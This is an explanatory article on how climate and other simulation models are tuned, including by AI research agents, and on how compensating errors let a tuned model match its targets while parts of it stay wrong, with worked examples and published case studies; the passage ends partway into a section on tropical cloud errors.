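# AI agents that tune scientific models, and the risk of compensating errors

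## How simulation models are tuned, and by whom

A simulation model is a computer program that computes a system's behaviour from equations for its parts. Nearly every large model contains some numbers that neither theory nor measurement determines, so modellers adjust them until the output matches observations they have chosen. They call this tuning, or calibration, and they call the quantities the tuned model has to match targets. Engineers tune models of batteries, and cosmologists tune simulations of how matter clusters into galaxies. Climate modellers, whose models are used to project global warming, have recognized the need to tune since at least the 1970s. They typically tune by hand, though some use optimization algorithms. In 2026, several research groups in various sciences gave parts of the job to AI agents built on language models.

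### What a climate model computes

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid of cells and moves forward in short time steps. At each step it computes winds, currents, temperature and humidity in every cell from the equations of fluid motion and the conservation of energy and mass. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical grid spacing of 25 to 300 kilometres, so one cell can hold hundreds of cumulus clouds that are too small for the grid to resolve.

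Modellers cannot leave clouds out, because clouds reflect sunlight, trap heat and produce rain. So they add parameterizations, which are simplified formulas that estimate the overall effect of a small or complex process from the quantities the model does compute. A formula for cloud cover may start from a cell's average relative humidity. Some of the air in the cell is moister than average, so cloud can form before the cell as a whole is saturated. The formula therefore includes a critical relative humidity at which cloud starts to appear, and lowering it produces more cloud in the model. A formula for convection may treat all the rising air in a cell as one plume, and then it needs an entrainment rate, the rate at which surrounding air mixes into the plume. Lamb (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, describes a common type of rain formula that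 sorts water into cloud droplets and raindrops and uses four rates to describe how drops collide and merge. Nobody can yet observe those collisions inside a cloud as they happen, so Lamb judged the formulas against a much more detailed simulation of droplets.

Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers*, describe three kinds of number in such formulas. Some are physical constants, such as the acceleration due to gravity. Others come from laboratory or field measurements and carry some uncertainty. A third group exists only because of the way modellers built the formula. For example, the "erosion rate" of a cloud in one widely used scheme corresponds to no well-defined physical process, so it cannot be measured. Modellers take a starting value and a plausible range for these numbers from theory, a rough estimate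 or finer simulations, and they tune the ones that are both uncertain and influential. In practice, these are mostly cloud parameters. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg has frequently used eight of them to tune its atmosphere model, ECHAM, including the entrainment rates for shallow and deep convection, the rates at which cloud water turns to rain, and the speed at which ice particles fall.

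Finer grids reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2* (2025) describes a global atmosphere model with cells 2.6 kilometres wide. Its developers still finished by tuning the model's outgoing heat radiation, adjusting the rate at which cloud ice turns to snow, a rate they call highly uncertain.

### Why one watt per square metre matters

About 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere, averaged over the globe. The Earth reflects roughly 100 of them and absorbs about 240, nearly all of which it radiates back to space as heat. The top-of-atmosphere balance is the sunlight absorbed minus the heat radiated. It was close to zero before industrialization. Today the Earth absorbs 0.5 to 1 watt per square metre more than it radiates, according to the estimates that US centres use, and most of the surplus goes into the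 ocean.

A model that starts with a false surplus does not keep it. It warms until the extra heat it radiates cancels the surplus, and then it sits in balance at the wrong temperature. If N is the false surplus and λ the change in the balance for each degree of warming (a negative number, since a warmer planet loses more heat), the eventual error in temperature is roughly

ΔT ≈ N / |λ|

Hourdin and colleagues give values of λ in climate models between −0.6 and −1.8 watts per square metre per degree. An excess of 1 watt per square metre therefore warms a model by roughly 0.6 to 1.7 °C, which is close to the range of about 0.5 to 1.5 °C they report from actual runs. For comparison, the observed warming since the start of the industrial era was about 1 °C when they wrote. Yet 1 watt per square metre is only 5 per cent of the net cooling effect of clouds, which observations constrain only to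 within several watts. Modellers cannot compute clouds accurately enough from physics alone to get the balance right, so they get it right by tuning.

The same λ largely determines a model's climate sensitivity, the long-run global warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the balance changes only a little with each degree, the model must warm a lot to offset the added greenhouse effect. To measure sensitivity, modellers usually quadruple the model's carbon dioxide abruptly, run it for 150 years, extrapolate to the warming at which balance would return, and halve that figure.

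### A tuning exercise, step by step

Developers start by tuning individual parameterizations. They compare each formula with field measurements or fine-scale simulations of the process it represents, often in a model of a single column of air. They then assemble the full atmosphere model and tune it as a whole before coupling it to an ocean model.

Schmidt and colleagues describe this sequence in detail for the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado. Its scientists first run the atmosphere and land for five to ten years with the sea surface held at temperatures observed around the year 2000. Fixing the sea surface saves computing time because the atmosphere settles much faster than the deep ocean. They first check the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere, aiming for the observed surplus of 0.5 to 1 watt per square metre. If the model misses this target,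 they change parameters that affect clouds.

One such change is to the fall speed of ice crystals. Crystals that fall faster leave the air sooner, so the model has less ice cloud. It then reflects less sunlight, which warms it, and lets more heat escape, which cools it. Hourdin and colleagues ran four model versions that share the same fall-speed formula and plotted both effects against the formula's scaling factor. The distance between the two curves is the balance, and the modeller picks a factor that gives the right distance. NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS) adjusted a different parameter for the same purpose. According to *GISS‐E2.1*, the description of one of its models, the team raised a critical relative humidity from 0.54 to 0.655 to get exact balance under 1850 conditions.

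After the balance, the NCAR team checks error scores for rainfall, temperature, surface pressure, wind stress on the ocean and the radiative effect of clouds. Improving one field often makes another less accurate, so somebody has to decide which matters more. The team also compares runs with pre-industrial and present-day pollution, to make sure that aerosols (airborne particles that reflect sunlight and alter clouds) do not cool the model by more than about 1.5 watts per square metre.

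Meanwhile, other groups tune the ocean, sea ice and land separately. The team then combines the parts and runs the full model under pre-industrial conditions, aiming for a balance of zero. This stage is hard because errors that the fixed sea surface had limited can now grow, as sea temperatures and ice move away from their observed patterns. If the imbalance settles above 0.1 to 0.2 watts per square metre, the team adjusts the cloud parameters again. If a run of a decade or so shows little drift, the team extends it to 50 or 100 years and looks at slower features, especially El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. Changing parameters doesn't fix every fault at this stage. In one version of the NCAR model, the Labrador Sea stayed too cold and icy, and the developers eased the problem by routing the local river water more accurately.

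Waiting for a coupled model to settle is no substitute for tuning it. Any model that conserves energy will eventually reach balance, but the ocean responds so slowly that, as Schmidt and colleagues remark, it might take "many thousands of years of integration to get to the wrong answer". For a model to count as settled under *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, its average imbalance in a pre-industrial run must stay under 0.5 watts per square metre and drift by less than 0.02 per decade.

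A team that changes a model's physics after tuning it has to tune it again. The developers of a machine-learned cloud scheme for ICON, a German climate model, retuned both the new version and the old one before comparing them. Their paper, *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026), states that any change to model physics requires retuning.

### Where centres differ

Modelling centres share most of their broad aims, especially the radiation balance, and mostly adjust the same uncertain processes, such as clouds and convection. They disagree on a few important points, most sharply on the role of twentieth-century warming. When Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 centres in 2014, 35 per cent rated that warming a very important or decisive consideration in development, and 30 per cent said they would not consider it at all. Some modellers regard the temperature record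 as an independent test, which loses its value if developers tune to it. Others think it would be odd to ignore one of the best observations available.

The practices that Schmidt and colleagues documented at six US centres show how many positions lie in between.

| Centre | Historical warming | Pre-industrial balance | Present-day surplus (W/m²) | Aerosol effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Present day must come out warmer than 1850 | Target | 0.5–1.0 | Cooling capped at 1.5 W/m² |
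| GFDL (ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA) | Not a target | Not a target | Positive, below 1.0 | Limited jointly with sensitivity |
| GISS (NASA) | Not a target | Target | Not a target | Effect on clouds set to −1 W/m² in simpler runs |
| NCAR | Must look reasonable, not tuned for | Target | 0.5–1.0 | Cooling capped at 1.5 W/m² |
| GMAO (NASA) | Not a target | Not applicable | Not a target | Not tuned |
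| NCEP (US weather service) | Not a target | Not applicable | Not a target | Not tuned |

The last two centres build models mainly to forecast days to seasons ahead, so they can check a parameter change against the weather that follows. For version 1 of its Climate Forecast System, which makes seasonal forecasts, NCEP built about ten candidate models and kept the one that predicted El Niño best.

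Schmidt and colleagues conclude that none of the six used the historical temperature trend directly as a target. The trend did, however, indirectly influence the choice of atmosphere model at GFDL, the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton. The team chose the model partly by the ratio between the effect of human emissions on the radiation balance and the model's sensitivity. They kept that ratio near its value in their previous model because that model had simulated past warming reasonably well. The finished model still warmed less than the real world did.

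The Max Planck team made past warming an explicit target, as team members Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) describe in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*. In 2013 the team corrected several programming errors in ECHAM and found that the corrected model had a climate sensitivity of about 7 °C, twice that of its predecessor. Its low tropical clouds dissipated rapidly as it warmed, which let in more sunlight. The predecessor had already warmed more than observed over the twentieth century, and the team did not want to reintroduce the errors. So the team decided to bring the sensitivity down to about 3 °C and discussed rejecting anything above 4 °C.

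The standard measurement of sensitivity would have taken weeks or months for each attempt. The team used a shortcut: two ten-year runs of the atmosphere alone, side by side overnight, one of them with the sea surface 4 °C warmer. The difference in the balance between the two runs, divided by the warming, gives an estimate of λ, and the team scaled the known sensitivity of the old model accordingly:

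new sensitivity ≈ old sensitivity × (old λ / new λ)

Halving λ doubles the estimated sensitivity. The strongest control on sensitivity was the entrainment rate for shallow convection, which the team multiplied by ten in an early test. Other controls had the drawback of also affecting rainfall over tropical land or the thickness of Arctic sea ice. At one point the sensitivity climbed back to 4.8 °C, and the team had to find out which parameters had caused it. The final model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C. Mauritsen and Roeckner say that the 3 °C target reflected the team's collective experience in 2014, not an elaborate analysis of the Earth's true sensitivity.

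It is less clear whether ordinary tuning, aimed only at the radiation balance, also shifts sensitivity. Schmidt and colleagues cite a 2012 study of the Max Planck model, by Mauritsen and colleagues, as evidence that equally valid tunings can give different sensitivities. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite the same study as showing that the usual tuning parameters had fairly little effect on sensitivity. The two readings are compatible if the effect was real but small. The 7 °C episode shows that an effect that is small in one version of a model may be larger in the next.

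### Parameter error and structural error

A model's output may be wrong because of parameter error, which is a poorly chosen number in an adequate formula. Tuning can remove this kind of error. The output may also be wrong because the equations leave out a process or give it the wrong form. Structural error is the part of the mismatch that remains whatever parameter values are chosen. For example, many climate models produce two bands of heavy rain over the tropical Pacific, one on each side of the equator, but observations show no such persistent pair. Generations of developers have failed to remove the second band by tuning.

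Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, describe two signs of structural error that can appear when modellers run a model many times with different parameter values. With a single target, the observation may lie outside the range covered by the runs. With several targets, the model may be able to match each one alone, but no set of values matches them all. Global averages make both signs harder to see, because a surplus in one region can offset a deficit in another, so Yang and colleagues compare their model with observations one latitude band at a time. Even then the diagnosis is uncertain, because satellite products have biases of their own, especially for clouds, and an error in the observations can look like an error in the equations.

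Lamb had an easier case, with a detailed simulation as the reference, and used it to separate parameter error from error in the form of the equations. The parameters of four published rain formulas, the oldest from 1969, had originally been fitted to other data. Lamb refitted them on one part of the reference simulations and tested the result on 100 others. Most of the formulas improved substantially, so much of their apparent weakness had been parameter error. The error that remained is more likely to come from the form of the equations. Nobody has an equivalent reference for the whole climate, so a team tuning a full model usually cannot tell how much of a mismatch tuning should be able to remove.

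The boundary between tuning a model and changing its structure is also partly conventional, because a programmer could code the choice between two convection schemes as one more parameter. Schmidt and colleagues define tuning as changes that keep the structure fixed and add no new physics.

### Who does the tuning

A human team makes every tuning decision. Its members choose the targets and their relative importance, pick the parameters, read the results in whatever detail they like, and stop when they are satisfied or out of time. They can also revise the goal halfway, as the Max Planck team did when it found a climate sensitivity of 7 °C. Mauritsen and colleagues called their institute's process "artisanal in character" because people both adjusted the parameters and judged the resulting models by hand. *Machine learning and the quest for objectivity in climate model parameterization* repeats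 the phrase. Much of the skill belongs to a few people with long experience of one model. According to *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026), hand tuning reveals little or nothing about how sensitive the model is to each parameter or how uncertain the chosen values are.

A numerical optimizer automates one of these decisions, which values to try next. People must first turn their aims into a score, a single number for how far the output is from observations. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model*, tuned 24 parameters of ICON's atmosphere this way with an old algorithm, Nelder–Mead. The algorithm keeps a small collection of trial settings, repeatedly discards the worst and tries a replacement based on the positions of the others. To save computing time, the team started with runs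 of two simulated days, then moved to seven, 30 and finally 365. The only manual step was choosing the metrics and parameters. For the standard version of ICON, automatic tuning and hand tuning produced almost indistinguishable maps of cloud-cover error, though overall errors were slightly smaller with automatic tuning.

Other algorithms include Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical approximation to the runs so far and uses it to pick the next one, and history matching, which rules out settings that fit badly and keeps the rest. All of these algorithms depend on what people specified at the start, so they can't reject a setting for a reason that is missing from the score, even if an expert would.

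A research agent is a language model that repeatedly runs code and simulations, reads the results and decides what to do next. It can use far more information than a score. According to *Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026), an agent can use the simulator's full output, plots and error messages to form a hypothesis about the physical cause of a mismatch, then choose parameters to test it.

*Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (Tirapongprasert and Ho, 2026) describes AgenticTuner, which divides the work of tuning a simulation of dark matter, gas, stars and black holes between people and an AI agent. People fixed the target, a curve describing how strongly matter clusters at different scales, which they had generated with the simulator itself. They also fixed the score, the allowed range of each of 12 parameters and the computing budget. A separate program calculated the score and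 ended the search once the match was good enough or the budget ran out. The agent decided which parameters to change, usually adjusting two to five and leaving the rest at their defaults. It also decided when to consult the simulator's source code, when to run a less compute-intensive approximation before a full simulation, and what to write in a notebook. The notes mattered because the system wiped the agent's working memory after every full simulation, so each new instance had only what was on file. People also gave the agent a written guide that listed known trade-offs between parameters and recommended which ones to hold fixed.

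Tirapongprasert and Ho gave their agent read-only access to the simulator's code, so it could change numbers but not equations. In Lamb's experiments, language models wrote new rain formulas and revised them over several rounds in response to test results. By Schmidt and colleagues' definition, this goes beyond tuning into model development.

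## What a compensating error is

A model contains a compensating error when two or more of its errors push an output in opposite directions and cancel, so that the output matches its target although parts of the model are wrong. The errors can be in the model's parameter values, equations or inputs. They only need to cancel closely enough that the remaining mismatch falls within the range the modellers accept. They also cancel only for a particular target under particular conditions. For example, errors that cancel in a climate model under today's climate may stop cancelling in a warmer one, which matters a great deal if the model is used for projection.

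Climate modellers expect such errors. According to Hourdin and colleagues, some avoid the word "calibration" because they know that adjusting parameters also compensates, "intentionally or not", for deficiencies they often cannot identify in the equations. Mauritsen and colleagues make the point more strongly in their 2012 paper on the Max Planck model, as quoted in Science of Doom's blog post *models on and off the catwalk part four* (2014). They say that when tuning improves a model, it usually does so through "compensation among model errors" rather than by bringing the parameters to their true values.

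A parameter such as the cloud erosion rate can be wrong in the sense that the formula containing it produces the wrong amount of cloud. The parameter itself corresponds to nothing measurable, so it has no true value.

### Two models that reflect the same sunlight

A very simple model of the sunlight that clouds reflect multiplies three numbers:

reflected sunlight = 340 × cloud fraction × cloud reflectivity

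Here 340 is the average sunlight in watts per square metre, cloud fraction is the share of the sky that clouds cover, and reflectivity is the share of incoming sunlight that a cloud sends back. The formula leaves out the heat that clouds trap and regional differences, but it is enough to show how a compensating error works.

| | Cloud fraction | Reflectivity | Reflected now (W/m²) | Reflected after losing 0.02 of cloud fraction | Change |
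|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 81.6 | 78.88 | −2.72 |
| Model B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 81.6 | 78.20 | −3.40 |

If Model A has the true values, Model B has 20 per cent too little cloud, and its clouds are 25 per cent too reflective. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, Model B's total reflected sunlight is exactly right. No measurement of that total can distinguish the two models, however precise it is or however many years it covers, but a measurement of cloud fraction can.

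If warming then reduces cloud fraction by 0.02 in both models, Model B absorbs an extra 3.40 watts per square metre and Model A an extra 2.72. Spread over 4 °C of warming, the difference of 0.68 comes to 0.17 watts per square metre per degree. That would move λ, the change in the balance for each degree of warming, from −1.0 to −0.83, for example, and raise the model's climate sensitivity by about a fifth. The two models would therefore project noticeably different warming, even though they reflect the same amount of sunlight today.

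The example also shows why compensating errors are hard to remove. A developer who corrects Model B's cloud fraction to 0.60 but leaves its reflectivity alone gets 102 watts per square metre, which is 20.4 too high. The correction makes one part of the model more accurate but makes the model much worse on the target. Hourdin and colleagues describe the same difficulty in real climate models, where a better formula often lowers a model's scores because developers had tuned and selected the older parts to work together. Heavier tuning of the old version makes it harder to show that the new formula is an improvement.

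### The general form

Peatier, Sanderson and Terray (2024), in *Exploration of diverse solutions for the calibration of imperfect climate models*, start from a standard statistical description of an imperfect model:

z = f(θ\*) + η

The observation is z, the model's output is f, and θ\* is the best set of parameter values. For parameters with a physical meaning, these would be the true values. The last term, η, is the structural error. Errors in the observations would add another term. Peatier and colleagues acknowledge that θ\* is hard to determine in practice for an imperfect model.

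Now suppose a modeller insists on matching the observation and finds a set θ̂ for which f(θ̂) = z. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

f(θ̂) − f(θ\*) = η

The tuned parameters must differ from the best ones by just enough to change the output by the structural error, η. For small shifts this becomes J δ ≈ η, where δ is the shift in the parameters and J holds the sensitivity of each target to each parameter. If η is large, there may be no parameter set that produces the required change, and the fit then absorbs only part of the error. The shift δ also alters every output that was not a target, and nothing in the fit makes those changes small or helpful.

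When η is not zero, a parameter error cancels a structural error. Suppose the real atmosphere has Model A's true clouds and also a haze, missing from the equations, that reflects another 3.4 watts per square metre. The observed total is then 85.0. A modeller who tunes only the reflectivity has to raise it to about 0.417, the only value that fits, although the true value is still 0.40. If warming then removes 0.02 of cloud fraction and the haze doesn't change, reflection falls by 2.83 watts per square metre in the tuned model and by 2.72 in reality.

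Many calibration methods allow for structural error by accepting a larger mismatch or by compromising between conflicting targets, but neither approach is safe. In controlled experiments with their own calibration method and a version of the NCAR atmosphere model, Yang and colleagues found that tolerating structural error biased the estimated parameters toward values that compensated for it.

One parameter error can also cancel another, as in Model B, even when the model has no structural error. This requires only a parameter shift δ for which J δ = 0, and such shifts always exist when the parameters outnumber the independent targets. With p parameters and m independent targets, the parameter sets that fit form a family with at least p − m dimensions. The cloud model has two parameters and one target, so its family is a curve made up of every pair whose product is 0.24. Tuning the eight usual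 ECHAM cloud parameters to the global radiation balance alone would leave seven dimensions free. Modelling centres use more targets, but many of them move together, and a second target that always moves with the first does not narrow the family further.

### Forcing against response

A compensating error can also involve the inputs that drive a model. Climate scientists call an imposed change in the radiation balance a forcing. Greenhouse gases exert a positive forcing and aerosols mostly a negative one. Hourdin and colleagues approximate the warming that results from a gradually increasing forcing F as

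ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ)

where κ describes how efficiently the deep ocean takes up heat. In climate models κ ranges from about 0.5 to 1.2 and the whole denominator averages about 2 watts per square metre per degree. With the forcing of around 1.7 that they give for 2003, the formula yields 0.85 °C. Many other pairs of forcing and response yield 0.85 °C too.

Two invented models have the same greenhouse forcing of 2.7 and the same κ of 0.8. One has an aerosol forcing of −1.0 and a λ of −1.2, so it warms by 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 °C. The other has stronger aerosol cooling, −1.425, and a λ of −0.7, so it also warms by 1.275 / 1.5 = 0.85 °C. Both reproduce the past equally well. If greenhouse forcing later rises to 4.0 and the aerosols disappear, the first model warms by 2.0 °C and the second by about 2.7 °C. Hourdin and colleagues warn that an overly high sensitivity can balance an overly strong aerosol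 effect in the twentieth century, and that the model will then overestimate future warming, when greenhouse gases dominate.

In 2007 Kiehl reported, in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, that total human forcing differed by a factor of two between models and tended to be lower in models with higher climate sensitivity. Tuning to past warming would produce this pattern, but the pattern alone does not prove that modellers did so. Song, Werapitiya and colleagues (2025), in *Radiative and Precipitation Processes Make it Easier to Match the Temperature Record*, examined 262 versions of NCAR's atmosphere model, created by varying 45 parameters without tuning to the historical record. They excluded 45 versions that produced far too much tropical ice cloud. Versions in which aerosols cooled the climate more strongly through clouds still tended to have cloud changes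 that amplified warming more.

Song and colleagues trace the link to how efficiently clouds turn their water into rain, which affects how close the clouds are to reflecting as much sunlight as they can. Clouds near that limit change little in brightness when pollution or warming alters their water content. So forcing and response can offset each other without anyone intending it, because they depend on the same process. Whether a given model contains a compensating error depends on whether its forcing and its response are both wrong, which the correlation across models doesn't show.

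*ClimateBench v2.0* includes a check for this sort of cancellation. The model runs with human aerosol emissions as the only change. It must cool, and its aerosol forcing in 2015 must be between −2.0 and −0.5 watts per square metre. This catches extreme cases, but the accepted range is wide because scientists know the real value poorly, and both of the invented models above would fall within it.

### Bias, equifinality and overfitting

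A plain bias, such as the second rain band over the tropical Pacific, is a mismatch that anyone can see by comparing a model's output with observations. In a compensating error, biases in at least two parts of the model cancel, leaving the target unbiased. Model B's cloud fraction is 0.12 too low and its reflectivity is 0.10 too high, but its reflected sunlight shows no bias. The parts can also be regions. When the target is a global average, a region that is too bright can offset one that is too dark.

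Equifinality means that different parameter sets match the targets about equally well. *Beware of complexity bias* (2026) recounts that Keith Beven's work brought the term into hydrology in the 1990s, after hydrologists had noticed that many parameter sets gave their models similar scores. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) gives a simple example. Land returns water to the air in three flows, which come from plants, from the soil and from rain caught on leaves. A model trained only on the total can divide it among the three flows in many ways.

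Hydrologists and climate modellers often discuss equifinality and compensating errors together, but either can occur without the other. Equifinality means that more than one parameter set fits the targets, and one of those sets may be correct. A compensating error is a property of a single tuned model. In the haze example, only one parameter value fits, so there is no equifinality, but that value is wrong. Adding targets until only one set fits therefore doesn't guarantee that the set is right. *Beware of complexity bias* cites a 2018 study in which Her and Seong fitted a hydrological model to several criteria at once, including high flows, low flows and seasonal flows. Equifinality fell substantially, but the model did not generalize any better.

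A third reason a parameter may have the wrong value in a model that fits is that it hardly affects the targets. The targets then don't constrain the parameter, and no other error is cancelling its error. The error would matter only if some other output, or the simulation of some other climate, depended on the parameter.

Overfitting, in the usual statistical sense, means fitting the accidents of a particular data set, such as the random weather of the years observed. New data of the same kind expose it, because the accidents do not repeat. Such data would not expose the error in Model B, because the model would match another century of reflected sunlight as well as it matched the first. Hourdin and colleagues use "overfitting" and "overtuning" more broadly, to mean improving a few scores while making behaviour elsewhere unphysical, which covers many compensating errors. The narrower sense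 is more useful here because the remedies differ. More data of the same kind helps reduce overfitting, but addressing a compensating error requires a different kind of observation, one that bears on the separate parts.

### Twin experiments

With real observations, nobody knows the true parameters, so a modeller can't easily tell whether a good fit hides errors. Researchers can avoid this problem with a twin experiment, in which they run the model with known parameters, treat its output as observations, and then try to recover the parameters by tuning. There is no structural error because the same model produced the data. If the tuned model matches the data but an influential parameter is still wrong, other parameters must be offsetting its effect.

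In *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, Paul and Proistosescu tested calibration on a single column of air from NCAR's atmosphere model, located over the Southern Great Plains of the United States. They varied 31 parameters governing cloud droplets and ice, convection and aerosols, and treated the default values as the truth. They ran the model with 100 parameter sets and again with 500. On each collection of runs they trained an emulator, a statistical approximation of the model, and used it to estimate the output for 10,000 more parameter sets.

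The best match from each of the four collections reproduced the vertical profile of cloud fraction to within about 0.01, but the parameter sets behind those matches had little in common. Each set had two or three parameters close to the truth, different ones each time, and the rest were scattered across their allowed ranges. Using the full history of the clouds instead of their average did not help, and neither did longer records, of up to 120 days. With 60 days of data, the mismatch in several outputs fell almost to zero, but the parameters still had a root-mean-square error of 0.3 to 0.4 on a normalized scale. If that scale runs from one end of each parameter's range to the other, this is about as good as guessing, since the error of a random guess would be 0.29 for a true value in the middle of the range and 0.58 for one at the end.

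Some of the scatter comes from parameters that hardly matter at this location rather than from compensation, since only about nine of the 31 parameters had a strong influence on the outputs. But the fall speed of ice is one of the most influential parameters in the model, and Paul and Proistosescu do not list it among the values that the best matches got right. Other parameters must have compensated for the error in it.

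They also tried a Bayesian method, which estimates how probable each parameter value is instead of choosing one best set. It recovered most of the nine influential parameters fairly well, with errors of 0.1 to 0.2, though the comparison favours it somewhat because this figure covers only those nine. But for one parameter, the extra warmth given to air that starts to rise in convection, the method produced a narrow range far from the true value, probably because other parameters were interacting with it. The radiation targets only weakly constrained even the influential parameters, while vertical cloud profiles constrained them much better. The weak constraint matters because climate modelling centres care most about the radiation balance, although one column of air over one site is very different from a global model. *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification*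 (2026) adds, more generally, that Bayesian calibration too can fail when observations constrain the parameters poorly or structural error dominates.

A second twin experiment, reported in *A Physics–ML Multi-Fidelity Strategy for Earth System Model Parameter Optimization* (Fahad, Singh and colleagues, 2026), used a small model of turbulence on a rotating planet, with six adjustable numbers. The researchers generated a target with known values, then started their optimizer from 17 different guesses and kept everything else the same. Some guesses began with errors more than 600 per cent above the reference score, but all 17 runs finished within 9 per cent of that score.

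Among the solutions within 3 per cent of the best score, one parameter, which corrects the model's energy, settled near a common value, while viscosity, drag and eddy diffusivity varied widely. Fahad and colleagues consider this spread consistent with the terms compensating for one another, but do not claim that every difference is harmless. The sixth parameter served as an accidental control. It had no effect because the program never called the routine that used it, yet its values also spread widely, so spread alone does not show compensation. The model is also much simpler than its description suggests, since its two levels do not influence each other, and Fahad and colleagues leave open whether full climate models would behave the same way.

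They suggest that reproducing the target may matter more than recovering one unique set of parameters. That seems right for a model that will only run under the conditions it was tuned for, but it doesn't follow for climate projection, where the conditions change by design. Models A and B reproduce the target equally well, but the choice between them matters as soon as the clouds begin to thin.

### Near-equal tunings of a full atmosphere model

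Peatier and colleagues looked for other ways to tune the atmosphere component of the French climate model CNRM-CM6 to match real observations. Its developers had already tuned it by hand. The team ran 102 versions over the years 1979 to 1981, each with different values of 30 parameters, and used the results to build an emulator. They emulated 100,000 versions, kept those that should do at least as well as the hand-tuned one, and picked 12 whose errors differed as much as possible. Then they ran those 12 in the actual model.

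Judged on surface temperature alone, the search succeeded. One version crashed, and the other 11 all had smaller errors than the hand-tuned model, scoring between 1.62 and 1.99 against its 2.01. But two versions with similar overall scores had different maps, one much too cold over North America and the other much too warm over central Africa.

With five variables (temperature, rainfall, surface pressure, and sunlight and heat at the top of the atmosphere), the result was weaker. Ten of 12 new versions ran to completion, and none beat the hand-tuned model on the combined score. Peatier and colleagues still count nine as comparable because they fall within one standard deviation of the hand-tuned model, measured by the spread among 40 climate models from around the world. This is a generous test. Of the ten versions, the one with the best rainfall had large errors in tropical sunlight and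 heat that pointed to poorly simulated clouds. Another had better radiation in the same regions but worse rainfall. A team that looked only at rainfall would have picked the first version despite its worse clouds.

The study also qualifies the counting argument that tuning 30 parameters to a handful of targets should leave an enormous number of good fits. Peatier and colleagues broke the differences between their 102 runs into spatial patterns, and the first five patterns reproduced the differences in overall temperature error with a correlation of 0.98. So the model's performance has far fewer than 30 effective degrees of freedom. They argue that this explains why hand tuning so often ends up near the best achievable result, and that the practice may be more robust than its critics assume.

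This result suggests that hand tuning does not miss much better settings, but it also shows how compensating errors could persist. If 30 parameters move the output in only a few ways, many combinations of them barely change it, and errors in those combinations can go undetected when the output is compared with the targets. The number of effective degrees of freedom may also be different for the response to warming than for today's climate. Peatier and colleagues did not test that response here, though they cite earlier work in which different calibrations of one model produced very different future climates. They also ignored uncertainty in the observations, and report that their results change with the choice of observational dataset.

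### When the compensation is deliberate

Suppose a team knows that its equations make the planet reflect too little sunlight. It has no better formula and no prospect of one, so it makes the clouds slightly too bright to restore the radiation balance, and documents the change. This is still a compensating error by the definition above, because two errors cancel and the model matches its target. The definition depends on the state of the model, not on anyone's intentions, so it doesn't settle whether the error is also a fault that the team should have avoided.

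There is a good case for leaving a climate model's clouds slightly too bright if that compensates for another error in its energy balance. Without that compensation, the model would have a false energy imbalance and drift to the wrong temperature, which would spoil the sea ice, the humidity and everything else that depends on temperature. Whether the error is acceptable also depends on what the model is for. Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025) points out that the model that best simulates global temperature in the 2010s may well not be the one that best simulates the loss of Arctic sea ice. For a study of present-day weather patterns, it could be sensible to accept slightly bright clouds in exchange for a correct energy balance.

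For projection the bargain is riskier, even when the modellers know exactly what they have done. Coupled models once relied on flux adjustments, artificial transfers of heat and moisture between ocean and atmosphere that kept the simulated climate close to the real one. A news article, *Climate modeling's fudge factor comes under fire*, describes how Nakamura, Stone and Marotzke at MIT planted an error in a climate model on purpose and then seemingly adjusted it away. The error still hampered the model's ability to predict future climates. They knew precisely what was wrong, since they had put it there, and the adjustment did not protect the projection. (It doesn't follow that the model would have predicted better without the adjustment.)

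Modelers can also lose track of a compensation. Saravanan (2021) compares model tuning to the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Over 800 years, builders repeatedly tried to correct the tower's lean, and they often had to compensate for the side effects of earlier corrections. If a later modeling team adds the missing reflection, its model will be too bright, and the team may blame the repair unless someone has told them about the compensating clouds.

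So a deliberate compensation is a fault when people rely on the model for results where the errors don't cancel, or when they present the matched target as evidence that the physics is right. If the team brightened the clouds to get the energy balance right, a correct balance isn't evidence that the model's clouds are right. Yang and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by dropping targets that the model can't match and accepting a visible bias. But they consider it practical and probably beneficial to add global averages as targets and keep these even when the model can't match them, so that constraints such as the energy balance still influence the parameters.

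## Known compensating errors in climate models

Researchers have documented compensating errors in climate models mainly in two ways. Some compared parts of a finished model with observations that its developers had not used as tuning targets. Others deliberately retuned a model to see how much its behaviour could change while it still matched the same targets. Nearly all the well-documented cases involve clouds, probably because modellers mostly adjust cloud parameters. The errors' effects on projections are less well documented, and in several cases nobody has measured them.

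### Tropical clouds that are too few and too bright

The best-known case involves the models submitted around 2012 to CMIP5, the fifth round of an international comparison project. Their developers had adjusted cloud parameters so that reflected sunlight and outgoing heat roughly matched observations and balanced each other. Nam, Bony and colleagues (2012) examined the clouds that produced those totals in *The 'too few, too bright' tropical low-cloud problem in CMIP5 models*.

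The climate models studied had too little low cloud over the tropics, and the low clouds they did produce reflected too much sunlight. The invented Model B is a simplified version of the same problem. The real models also had a third error, too much high cloud above the low cloud. Because high clouds trap a lot of heat, this offset part of the excess reflection.

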